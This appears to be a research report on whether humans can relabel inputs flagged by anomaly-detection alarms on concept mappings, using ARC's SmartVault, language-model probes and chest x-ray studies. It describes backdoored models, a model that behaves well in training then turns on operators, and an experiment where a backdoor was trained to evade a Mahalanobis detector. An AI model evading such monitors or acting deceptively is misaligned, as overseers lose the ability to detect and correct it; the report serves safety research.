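# Can humans relabel the inputs that trigger concept-mapping alarms?

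## Concept mappings, alarms and what counts as a repair

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing internal states, which are long lists of numbers. People who supervise the network often care about something the output doesn't show, such as whether a plan it proposes would keep a building secure. One way to find out is to learn a *concept mapping*, a rule that infers the human concept from the internal states. Developers fit the mapping on examples where they know the answer and then apply it where they don't, and there it can fail without any visible sign. An *alarm* is a separate detector that fires when the mapping may not apply to an input, which is then called a *flagged input*. The obvious remedy is *relabeling*, which means asking a person for the right answer, adding it to the training data and fitting the mapping again. But the inputs that set off alarms may be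 the ones for which people don't know the right answer.

### The SmartVault and its reporter

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The building guards a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. No human can operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects the camera to show next. People rate such videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

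A video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because a plan might put a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens. But the predictor could hardly forecast the camera's view correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal states. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". The reporter is a concept mapping with a question-and-answer interface. Its training data come from easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens.

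Two different reporters fit those data. Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $a$ for the actions and $v$ for the whole video, including both the observed start and the predicted rest. The *direct translator* computes $T(z)$, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The *human simulator* computes $H(v,a)$, the answer a human observer would give after seeing the video and the actions. On the easy scenes the observer is always right, so $T(z)=H(v,a)$ and both reporters have the same training loss. They give different answers when a plan fools the observer. A single human error in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the error. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*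 (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built reporters of a kind by training language models to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal states. These oracles are still unreliable. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four of them on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles named the word in 17% to 65% of samples, and their stated numerical confidence was not a useful guide to which answers were right. One oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers. A wrong answer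 also doesn't show where the fault lies, because a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses.

Failures in simpler mappings can be harder to notice. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes/no questions. They then replayed long conversations to the model, one about its consciousness and one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. They added the second, more outlandish conversation partly because it is debatable what counts as a true answer about a model's consciousness. The classifier kept working on general science questions, so spot checks on general questions would have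 found nothing wrong. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, its classifications flipped, and it labeled true answers as false.

### What an alarm measures

An alarm can respond to an unusual input or to unusual processing of an input. Footage of the vault during a power cut may be unlike anything in the training data, but the predictor may process it much like any other dark room. A detector that only compares images would flag this footage. It would miss a theft if the footage looked like an ordinary quiet night, even if the predictor's output depended on the diamond having been swapped.

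In 2022 Christiano proposed an alarm of the other type in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). The method starts with a trusted dataset of scenes in which the diamond appears to stay put and really does. On these scenes the predictor's output has a very specific regularity, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from several camera angles and stays the same over time. The next step is to find an explanation, $\pi$, of how the predictor's weights produce this regularity. If the predictor simulates physics, $\pi$ might involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new input, the method tests whether $\pi$ explains that forecast too. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture is just as stable as before, but a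 stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains it, so the alarm fires.

Real trusted data will contain many reasons for a diamond to appear safe, and perhaps a little undetected tampering. Christiano's answer is to be pessimistic about which reasons are good. Suppose reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the safe-looking scenes in the trusted data, with the shares adding up to 1, and suppose the developers are confident that all the bad reasons together account for less than $\varepsilon$. Any set $S$ of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the scenes might then be the full set of good ones. If $r_k(x)$ is the share of the effect on a new input $x$ that reason $k$ explains, the score is

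$$s(x)=\min_{S:\ \sum_{k\in S}p_k\,\ge\,1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k\in S} r_k(x),$$

and a low score sets off the alarm. Take some invented shares: nobody touched the diamond in 99.94% of scenes, a guard stopped a thief in 0.05%, and someone tampered with the camera in 0.01%, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%. A set that leaves out tampering still covers enough of the data, so a tampered scene scores 0. But a set that leaves out the guard covers enough as well, and a scene the guard saved also scores 0.

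The alarm fires when the diamond appears on camera for a reason that was rare or absent in the trusted data. That reason may be bad, but it may also be a clever new defense by the AI. The people in charge therefore learn that the usual explanation for "diamond on camera" doesn't cover this case, but not where the diamond is.

This is still a plan, and ARC conceded that it had no adequate notion of "explanation" and that finding explanations in a real network might be impossible. Empirical researchers work without such a notion. In a research agenda for the field, Erik Jenner defines a detection task by a function (usually a neural network), a set of trusted inputs on which its behavior counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's designers can't see which untrusted inputs are anomalous, since with those labels they could train an ordinary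 classifier. He adds that the field has no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so each experiment has to include an anomaly that everyone would recognize as one.

### How good the detectors are

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a name like "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when a name like "Bob" did. The tasks included addition, sentiment and city populations. For each task, the detectors' trusted set contained only Alice-type questions from the easiest quarter of the data. The detectors were then tested on both types of question from the hardest quarter, with names that had not appeared in the trusted set. This setup resembles the SmartVault fairly closely, because the cases that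 matter are harder than the trusted examples.

A typical detector in the study records the activations on trusted questions, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a new activation $h$ by its Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$, which is the distance from the mean scaled by the spread of the trusted activations. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data reached 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that also used the unlabeled test questions reached at most 0.94 and 0.79.

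Scores varied widely across tasks. The best detector on each arithmetic task scored at least 0.97 on both models, but on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks the detectors averaged close to 0.5 or below. This is partly because Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently on three of those tasks, which left little to detect. It did learn to on city populations and sentiment, yet the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. Johnston and his co-authors conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, but that the method may be good enough for low-stakes uses.

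Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer. In their tables, the best detector on Mistral that used only trusted data did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.86) as on those where they differ (0.84). It was picking up how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. People who review flagged inputs should therefore expect some that need no correction, and they can't tell which from the alarm alone.

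The strongest recent results come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026). The method works with the network's weights rather than its activations. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the loss on every input. For a new input, the loss measures how far the changed network departs from the original network's answer. If the network handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ is the correlation between its loss $\phi_x(w)$ and the loss $\ell(z_i;w)$ on each trusted example $z_i$, averaged over all trusted examples, where $w$ is the network's weights. A low score means that nothing in the trusted set accounts for what the network did with $x$.

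They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger switches on. On small language models it scored between 0.98 and 1.00, including on a backdoor triggered by a biography describing a software engineer, where rival detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On image models it scored 0.93 and the best rival 0.83, on a scale where a useless defense gets 0.5. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, though, the scores dropped to 0.63 and 0.59. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on arithmetic, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. It has therefore not yet been tested on the jump from easy to hard questions that makes the quirky models a fair stand-in for the vault. It is also slow, taking about 26 seconds to score one input on an 8-billion-parameter model.

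A planted backdoor is a sharply separate mechanism, and nobody knows whether a model's natural misbehavior separates as cleanly. Still, detection has improved a good deal in a year, so it is worth asking what happens after an alarm fires correctly.

### From a flagged input to a retrained mapping

Suppose the SmartVault's search finds a plan of several hundred actuator commands. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, the reporter outputs "yes", and the alarm fires. The operators hold the plan back and give the video and the commands to a labeler. They then add the labeler's answer to the training set and retrain the reporter.

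Relabeling helps only if the human's label is correct. She may be unable to see the relevant fact, or the concept may not settle the case, and if she goes by the video she will answer "yes" whether or not the diamond is a fake. A wrong "yes" does more harm than leaving the case unlabeled, because the direct translator then makes an error on the training data and the human simulator makes none. Retraining therefore pushes the reporter toward the human simulator, which fails whenever people are fooled.

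A correct label also has to generalize to similar inputs. A large network can memorize one new example as an exception, answering "no" for this exact plan and "yes" for the next one that swaps the diamond by a different route. The labeler also has to answer in time. While they study several hundred commands, the vault runs without the plan, and if a thief is already inside, holding the plan back is also risky.

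A *repair* is a change that makes the mapping correct on the flagged input and on others like it. If $c(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, and $N$ is the set of inputs that share whatever made the flagged one unusual, the new mapping $m'$ must satisfy $m'(x)=c(x)$ for every $x$ in $N$. This condition doesn't require the alarm to stop. A repaired mapping may still trigger it, because the predictor still handles these inputs in a way the trusted data don't cover.

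The reverse case is more dangerous, because silencing an alarm is easy. Operators can raise the threshold, or they can add the flagged input to the trusted set, which looks like learning from it. Lyons Keenan and his co-authors found that when backdoored images made up 5% of the trusted set, detection of the same backdoor fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with one way of combining the scores and from 1.00 to 0.88 with another, while adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The alarm had become less sensitive to that anomaly, but the network was as faulty as before.

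Training against the alarm can silence it more thoroughly. Jenner lists as an open question whether a model trained this way would stop tampering with its sensors or only learn to evade the detector. An experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues shows that evasion is possible, so a team that watched only its alarm rate could mistake evasion for progress. They trained a backdoored model with an added penalty for activations that a Mahalanobis detector would score as unusual. The backdoor still worked every time, and the detector's score was 0.66, compared with 0.94 for a similar backdoor trained without the penalty.

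Christiano saw the difficulty with labels when he proposed the alarm. He was discussing a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves its own ends, then turns against its operators once deployed. He wrote in ARC's proposal that if the alarm catches this, the operators can shut the system down and retrain on the offending datapoint. He acknowledged that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or the operators might have "no way to get adequate supervision on those datapoints even once they are flagged". They would then need some other mechanism.

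## Why a person may be unable to label an input

Operators can lack adequate supervision for a flagged input for different reasons. Someone looking at a faked picture needs different help from someone who never learned to read an x-ray, and neither kind of help is useful if people haven't decided what they mean by a word. In this report, an input is *judgeable* if the available people would label it correctly and reliably with the time and information they have. An input can fail this test in at least five ways, and it can fail even when everyone involved believes it has passed.

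### Five causes and a disguise

As before, $c(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. Let $o$ be everything the labeler can observe about that input, such as the footage and the actuator commands.

With a *hidden fact*, $c(x)$ has a definite value but $o$ is compatible with both answers. Footage of a real diamond and footage of a good replica may match pixel for pixel. If a share $p$ of the situations that would produce this footage contain the real diamond, even a perfect reasoner who sees only the footage is right at most $\max(p,1-p)$ of the time. If one such scene in four contains a fake, the best she can do is answer "yes" every time, and she is then wrong on every fake. Friedl and colleagues build this condition into their account of eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns variables hidden from the person who interacts with the AI system.

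*Missing expertise* means that someone with the right knowledge could work out the answer from $o$, but the labeler can't. For example, a gemologist might notice that the stone on the screen scatters light the wrong way, while a night guard would not.

With *missing knowledge*, $o$ determines the answer, but nobody can work it out yet. People can't confirm that $o$ contains the answer by examining it themselves, but developers can train a model to predict the answer from $o$ and check its predictions against records from another source.

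An *open concept* is a case where $c(x)$ has no value yet. People with every relevant fact and unlimited time would still have to decide whether the word applies. If the vault's AI grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the pedestal, more sensor data won't settle whether "the diamond" is still there.

A *late answer* is one that the labeler could find, but only after the decision is due. This is the mildest condition for repairing a concept mapping, because a label that arrives a week later can still go into the training set, even though it comes too late to help the diamond's owner.

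A labeler can also make a *confident error*, giving the wrong answer and feeling sure of it. The mistake usually comes from a hidden fact or a gap in knowledge, so this isn't really another cause. It needs its own name because any measure of judgeability that relies on confidence or agreement will count the input as judgeable, since the labeler answers quickly and colleagues with the same blind spot agree with her. The other conditions at least sometimes lead the labeler to say "I don't know". Similarly, Christiano and colleagues rule out training the reporter directly on hard scenes because they expect that human evaluators would often get them wrong.

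### The tampered camera

A fake diamond and a picture in front of the lens are the standard examples of a hidden fact. Christiano and his co-authors stress that such facts are ordinary. People understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room, and the question is about the room, not about what the AI is "trying" to do. Operators wouldn't have to understand how the tampering worked. If they asked whether the video shows what is really happening and got a truthful "no", they could reject the plan even if they couldn't follow its several hundred commands.

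The vault's owners could try to uncover hidden facts by installing more cameras and pointing them at each other, so that a plan would have to fool all of them at once. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might still fool every sensor. They also think it is dangerous for operators to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

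The labeler in this example receives the commands as well as the video, though, so the theft may not be a purely hidden fact. Suppose that the commands, the early footage and the laws of physics together imply that the diamond left through the ceiling. Then her evidence contained the answer, and she lacked the skill or the time to extract it. Her problem would be missing expertise or a late answer, whereas the theft would be a hidden fact for someone who had only the video. Calling an input unjudgeable therefore makes little sense without saying what evidence the labeler has. That evidence also affects the choice of helper, since an engineer who can simulate the actuators might settle a case that no expert on doctored video could.

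### What radiologists don't see in an x-ray

Medical imaging provides the clearest real example of people lacking the knowledge to label an input. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image classifiers to predict whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. The classifiers' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest x-rays from datasets they had not trained on. The classifiers also worked on CT scans and, less well, on mammograms.

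The team then tried hard to find out what the classifiers were picking up. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, barely above chance, and diagnostic labels gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. When the team filtered out the coarse structure of the images, its radiologists could no longer recognize them as x-rays, but the classifiers still did well. In most cases the classifiers did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. No region of the body consistently accounted for the predictions.

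Gichoya and her co-authors mention a widespread belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible for a person, but they didn't test it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three board-certified radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, to label sex, age and race from 480 chest x-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex but only slightly better than guessing on race. The researchers also fitted a linear classifier, effectively a concept mapping, to the internal states of CheXzero, a model that had learned from x-rays and their written reports without being given the patients' demographics. The classifier scored 0.78 at identifying Black patients. However, the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the test doesn't show how well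 they could learn to do it.

Developers who wanted race labels for such images could get them by asking the patients, whereas a panel of radiologists would be nearly useless. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) mentions similar cases, in which models predict smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and pain from knee x-rays. A cuff can measure blood pressure and patients can report their pain, so nobody has to judge either from the image.

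Later research has partly explained the race signal. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the signal lies in pixel brightness rather than visible anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a count of gray levels alone makes classification feasible, and that technical settings such as the view from which the x-ray was taken contribute a good deal.

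The signal for race also seems weak in images of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that race prediction from heart ultrasound was less accurate than age or sex prediction, generalized poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), classifiers of heart MRI scans focused mainly on regions outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around it cut their accuracy almost to chance. The signal can be strong in other kinds of images, however. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a model trained to predict race from mammograms.

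Missing knowledge can therefore become missing expertise once researchers work out where a signal comes from. Until then, a person looking at the images can't tell whether a mapping called "race" depends on the patient or on the machine's settings. If a hospital changed those settings and an alarm fired, the radiologist couldn't judge from the image whether the mapping's answer was still correct and would need the patient's record. Even a correct answer wouldn't show that the network uses the information. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it and fitted a race classifier to its internal states. The classifier scored 0.64, which is above chance, but they caution that models may detect race without relying on it for a diagnosis.

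Even here, the concept's boundaries are not fully settled. Gichoya and her co-authors define race as a social, political and legal construct and treat patients' own reports as the truth. They left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently. A better classifier can't settle which categories to use when two hospitals' forms list different ones.

### A mirror-imaged dog and a mirror-imaged diamond

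An example from an online debate among AI alignment researchers combines several of these conditions. A surgical robot finds a plan that would turn someone's pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirrored body can't use the forms found in ordinary food, so the dog would be unable to digest anything on Earth and would starve. Before the operation, the robot's operators ask the owner to look at the predicted result and say whether the dog is healthy.

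An owner who has never heard of molecular handedness would say "yes" without hesitation. This is a confident error. Today its cause is missing expertise, since a biochemist could have warned her, but before chemists discovered handedness the cause would have been missing knowledge. Examining the dog more closely wouldn't help, because even an autopsy would find normal organs. Waiting would help, but the dog would be harmed.

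Even people who understand the chemistry might disagree about whether to call an animal "healthy" if its body works flawlessly but it can't live on this planet, so the concept may be open here. The owner doesn't need to settle this. She can ask whether the dog will be able to eat, which has a clear answer, and that answer is enough for her to refuse the operation.

Now suppose that the same operation mirrors the diamond in the vault. The diamond is still there, and hardly any owner would mind, because what people value in a diamond survives. Moving or rotating either object is harmless, but mirroring is harmless only for the diamond. No rule about geometry alone could distinguish the two objects in this way. Designers could forbid mirroring everywhere and lose little, but some other transformation would raise the same problem. An alarm that responds to unusual geometry might well fire on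 both objects, and the labeler would have to know that the change is trivial for the diamond and fatal for the other.

### Teddies grown from human brain tissue

In the dog example, the difficulty comes mostly from a single missing fact. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong tried to construct a case that stays difficult after people have heard the whole story. An AI system runs a company and has learned from examples of good and bad executive decisions and the resulting changes in the share price. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. Everything that follows is part of its plan. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down for good. The shareholders gain status from owning the only such teddies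 in existence, and the teddies turn out to be good listeners who manage their owners' social media accounts superbly.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which familiar concepts fail to settle whether the AI did a good job for the shareholders. First, the share price has gone to zero while the shareholders have gained something else, though people can at least try to compare the two by estimating what the teddies are worth to their owners. Second, people must judge whether it was acceptable to create the teddies at all, which is harder. Armstrong hopes readers will react as he does: "I need to think about this more, and I need more information".

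That reaction combines a need for more information with a need for more thought. More information might reveal whether the teddies can suffer or have preferences, which are questions of fact, though perhaps nobody can answer them yet. Even with those answers, people would still need to think. They would compare the teddies to pets, to servants or to the misuse of human remains, and Armstrong thinks the verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and on how someone tells the story. Two careful labelers could therefore disagree without either having made a mistake. If developers averaged their labels, the result wouldn't measure a fact that existed before the labeling.

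Armstrong also thinks that people extend their values in "non-stupid" ways. For example, they rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise the share price. If he is right, labelers could reliably reject some answers in an open case even when they can't agree on the correct one. Developers could use these rejections, although they provide less information than a label.

### Can anyone tell where the plain cases end?

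The mirrored dog came from a debate about how much open concepts matter. One side points out that many cases have a clear answer that people can't see, and argues that these are the cases to worry about. The Alignment Research Center takes this view of its own research problem, which it limits to "straightforward" questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model.

Supporters of this view add that a planner can avoid ambiguous cases. If the reporter can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and the vault's search procedure accepts only plans that get a clear "yes", the procedure never has to decide whether a diamond taken apart atom by atom and reassembled is the same diamond. It can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone. Similarly, people who want nobody to fall into a volcano don't need a definition of "person" that covers every possible arrangement of molecules. They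 can stick to futures in which it is obvious whether anyone fell in.

The other side accepts that plain cases exist but asks how a system would recognize where they end. When people meet something new, they often adjust their concepts, and their goals determine which adjustment they choose. At a paragliding event, the organizers sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The facts were clear, but the organizers still had to decide how to treat the visitor, and that depended on why they cared about licenses. A system that stops extending a concept wherever people would want to revise it must therefore have some information about what people value. It's unclear how the system could have learned this from its training labels, which were answers to neutral questions about where a diamond is. The proponents support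 this with an argument about extending a mapping one safe step at a time, though they concede that they have no formal proof of impossibility.

Critics reply that neutral data can still provide a warning. If every licensed pilot in the training set was also experienced, a system can detect that a new case has one feature without the other and decline to answer, without any theory of values. The other side answers that new cases are common. A diamond in a position that the training set never covered is also new, and a system that refuses to answer about it isn't very useful. The system has to ignore harmless novelties and stop at dangerous ones, and the mirrored dog shows that the two can be geometrically identical. Refusing all sophisticated plans would be safe, but developers with laxer standards would then build more capable systems.

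Another criticism is that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers but ends by requiring answers in cases where the question itself has become unclear. This seems right about the camera, since tampering doesn't become an open concept just because other cases are open. But nobody in the debate estimates what share of dangerous cases are clear-cut, so the claim that the clear-cut cases are the ones that matter is still a judgment.

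The skeptical argument also has less force against relabeling than against a system that extends a concept from a fixed set of answers, because relabeling involves a person who can apply her own values. Once somebody tells the dog's owner that her pet would starve, she can refuse the operation without having a theory of health. But if she doesn't know that handedness matters, she won't think to ask about digestion, so somebody has to tell her. There are thousands of other true things one could tell her about a mirrored dog, and picking out the one she needs takes some grasp of what she wants for her pet. So choosing which facts to show a labeler can require knowledge of human values, even when the case has a plain answer.

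### Matching the remedy to the condition

Operators will often not know which condition they face, but they can learn something by changing one thing at a time. If a new camera changes the labeler's answer, the problem was probably a hidden fact. If informed people agree on every fact and still give different labels, the concept is probably open. Confident error is harder to catch because nobody asks for help. To find it, operators have to mix in cases whose answers they know from another source.

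| Condition | Remedy that could address it | Remedy that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | New evidence, such as another sensor, an inspection or a truthful report of what the model represents | A more skilled labeler with the same evidence |
| Missing expertise | Someone who has the knowledge, or training for the labeler | A second labeler with the same background |
| Missing knowledge | A record or measurement from another source, or research into the signal | The best available expert looking at the same input |
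| Open concept | A decision about how to use the concept, or a narrower question that has a plain answer | More evidence, if people already agree on the facts |
| Late answer | A safe way to postpone the decision, or faster analysis | A slower and more thorough review |
| Confident error | Comparison with independently known answers, or with what later happens | Asking the labeler how sure she is, or a vote among people with the same blind spot |

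## The argument that alarms select the inputs people cannot judge

Any of these conditions can make an input hard to label, whether or not an alarm fires on it. The objection to relabeling is that alarms concentrate such inputs, so that the vault's operators send their labeler the very scenes on which her answers are worth least. In its simplest form the argument has four premises:

1. Developers fitted the concept mapping to inputs that people could label.
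2. The mapping is correct on inputs near those and fails on inputs far from them.
3. The alarm fires where the mapping fails.
4. Inputs are missing from the labeled set because people couldn't label them.

Therefore, flagged inputs are the ones people can't judge.

The first three premises show only that a flagged input is unlike the labeled ones, and an unfamiliar scene can still be easy to judge. If the owners painted the vault green, an alarm might well fire, but anyone could tell whether the diamond was there. The fourth premise has to rule out such cases, so the argument depends mainly on it.

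### Why ambiguous inputs are missing from training data

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, offers a mathematical model of how inputs go missing. A group of $S$ labelers independently classify an image $x$, and each of them picks class $y$ with probability $p_y(x)$. If the image is ambiguous, they pick at random. The curators keep the image if all $S$ labels agree and drop it otherwise, so

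$$P(\text{kept}\mid x)=\sum_y p_y(x)^S .$$

If seven labelers are sorting images of cats and dogs, and each would label a given image "cat" 99% of the time, the curators keep that image with probability 93%. This probability falls to 48% if each would say "cat" 90% of the time, and to 1.6% if they choose at random. The remaining images form two clusters with a nearly empty strip between them, where the ambiguous animals would have been. A classifier fitted to this dataset therefore has almost no examples from the region where people hesitate.

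Real curators do something similar. The labelers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and one of the dataset's creators then checked every label. The creators of ImageNet, a much larger set, required several paid online workers to agree. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes such filtering as typical. Other researchers later had about 50 people label each CIFAR-10 test image. For almost half of the images, everyone agreed, and for more than three-quarters, at most two people dissented.

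Aitchison developed the model to explain why Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights, often predict better when researchers artificially reduce their uncertainty. In his account, a label in a curated set stands for $S$ agreeing labels, and a method that counts it only once is too uncertain. Reducing uncertainty should therefore help more on curated data. He tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images that dozens of volunteers had classified. Reducing the uncertainty changed the test error by about 20% on a random selection of images, but by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement.

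Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found no such benefit on CIFAR-10 or on a dataset of house numbers when the training data contained no artificially altered copies of the images, even though curators had filtered both datasets. They could produce the effect by using trained networks as simulated labelers, but only when they curated the test images too. They also point out that real curators often tolerate some disagreement, so unanimity is the extreme case, and that the papers introducing the two datasets don't record how many people labeled each image. Aitchison calls his own model "highly simplified". But this dispute is about whether curation explains the puzzle. The fourth premise requires only that the images were filtered, and the labeling instructions are good evidence that they were.

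### Inputs that go missing for other reasons

Filtering by agreement causes some of the gaps in a labeled set. Others exist because labels cost money, because some events are rare, or because nobody collected the input. For example, the training data may not include a vault during an earthquake because no earthquake occurred while the data was being collected.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) in effect looked for such inputs. They repeated the construction of ImageNet's test set with new photographs from the same website and period, and measured the share of workers who selected each photograph as an example of its class. They assembled three test sets of 10,000 correctly labeled images each. Compared with the original test set, existing classifiers scored 2.1 percentage points higher on the set whose images workers selected 93% of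 the time on average, 3.2 points lower on the set at 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the set at 73%.

Accuracy fell along with agreement, as it should if the argument for selection is right, but the original test images had a selection rate of only 71% in the same experiment. So people recognized the new images about as readily as the old ones, and the classifiers still failed on many more of them. Part of this gap in accuracy may be an artifact, because *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that noise in the measured selection rates made the new images' true rates lower than intended. But Recht and his co-authors also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and the images in it that were hardest for the classifiers were not significantly harder for people.

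The filters also remove inputs that people can judge. CIFAR-10's labelers had to reject any photograph with two equally prominent objects. A person can name both animals in a picture of a cat beside a dog, but the dataset allowed only one label per image.

A more worrying gap in the fourth premise is that curators who filter by agreement will keep confident errors that labelers share. Suppose a replica of the diamond is so good that each labeler would call it real 99% of the time. By the same calculation as for the cat, seven labelers would unanimously approve the scene with probability 93%, and it would enter the training set with the wrong label. Scenes that fool people in this way are therefore not missing from the training set, and an alarm may never fire on them because they resemble what the developers trust.

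### Testing the other premises

The first premise is true of the SmartVault because its developers deliberately train the reporter on scenes that people can follow. It is false for the chest x-rays, because the race labels came from patients and no radiologist could have supplied them by looking at the images. An alarm on the mapping for race can hardly select images that are harder to judge than the training images, because people couldn't judge race from those either.

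The second premise treats distance from the training data as if it were difficulty for people. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, show that the two can differ. They took true and false statements and added typos, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then tested how well a classifier could separate true from false using a language model's internal states. On simple unaltered statements, the classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. In all four model families tested, the scores fell as the text became more improbable to the model. This also happened on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. A typo rarely stops a person from judging whether a statement is true, and anyone who reads French can judge the translation.

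This is more troubling than a failure far from the training data, because Haller and his colleagues fitted a new classifier to each altered set and so trained it on the same kind of text they tested it on. The model's internal states themselves separated truth from falsehood less cleanly. A concept mapping can therefore be hard to repair even on inputs that people can label easily.

Mappings can also fail because they rely on the wrong feature, and a person may spot such a mistake at a glance.

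Whether the third premise holds depends on the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common kinds. One responds to uncertainty about which label to assign, and the other to unusual internal states. Neither directly measures whether an answer is wrong. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could pick out pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because telling cats from trucks had not required the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. A person would have had no trouble recognizing the dogs, so in this test the alarm missed inputs that people can judge.

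When Li and her co-authors set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 models. These detectors also tended to give false alarms on ordinary ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. ARC similarly noted about its own proposed alarm that a model may process an innocuous input anomalously and an outlier normally. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the alarm fired about as reliably when Bob's rule of thumb gave the right answer as when it gave the wrong one.

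Almost by definition, one type of alarm selects inputs that people cannot judge. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, turned the curation model into a detector. It scores each input by the probability that the labelers would disagree, $1-\sum_y p_y(x)^S$, using the classifier's output to estimate $p_y(x)$. The score is highest when every class is equally likely. If the estimate is good, the alarm fires on exactly the inputs that curators would have dropped.

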